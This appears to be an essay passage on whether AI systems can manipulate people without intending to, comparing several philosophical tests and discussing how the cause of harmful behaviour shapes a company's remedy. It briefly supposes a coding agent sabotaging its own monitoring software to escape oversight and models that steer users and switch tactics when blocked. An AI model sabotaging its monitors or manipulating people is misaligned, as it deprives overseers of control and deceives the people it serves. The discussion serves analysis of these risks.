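*Manipulative Machines*, by Pepp and colleagues, rejects the requirement that manipulation be intentional. The simplest view without that requirement counts any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making as manipulation, but this includes too much. In the paper's example, someone triggers a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues aim to revise the view so that it covers manipulative algorithms but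 not cases like Daniel's. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* introduces the paper for a general audience.

One way to draw that line is to ask whether the influence occurs because of its effect. A recommender may show angry posts because similar posts kept people clicking during training, whereas the stranger's effect on Daniel is an accident. This test would count a sentence as manipulation if the system learned to produce it because its effect was rewarded, even without a plan, but not if the system produced the same sentence by imitation alone.

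Klenk's view that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals real reasons to the other person suggests a different test. Researchers could vary whether a storm is forecast for New York. If the assistant raises the weather just as often when the forecast is fine, it is ignoring whether the customer has a reason to stay at home. Researchers would not need to establish what the assistant was trying to achieve. However, the test would miss an assistant that manipulates selectively, mentioning storms only when they are real and a booking has failed.

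*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the relevant way. This test depends on what happened to the person rather than on the machine's state. The customer who stays at home because the company hid a failed booking from her has a complaint whether or not the chatbot had a plan. For a company deciding whether to compensate her, what happened to her seems a better starting point than the chatbot's state.

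### Decisions that depend on the cause

The cause matters more when a company has to choose a remedy. Singh and colleagues imagine a coding agent that puts a bug into the software that monitors it. If the agent misunderstood its task, clearer instructions and a corrected file may be enough. If it was trying to escape monitoring, the company also needs to check the agent's other work, and the agent may try another way to escape even if a new prompt prevents this bug.

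Whether the behaviour is instrumental also affects how we should expect a model to act in new situations. A model that steers people as a means to an end should switch methods when one stops working, so blocking a single method will not be enough. A model that copies a familiar story should behave better in settings that don't resemble that story. Google DeepMind draws a similar distinction between accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to unintended harm, and misalignment, in which a model pursues its own agenda. Accidents can be just as harmful when the model has access to email or money.

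Companies and regulators often have to act before they know the cause. High stakes can justify acting on weaker evidence, although Summerfield and colleagues are right that they do not make the evidence stronger. A company could reasonably take away an agent's access to its monitoring software because of a 10% chance that the bug was deliberate, without claiming that it was.
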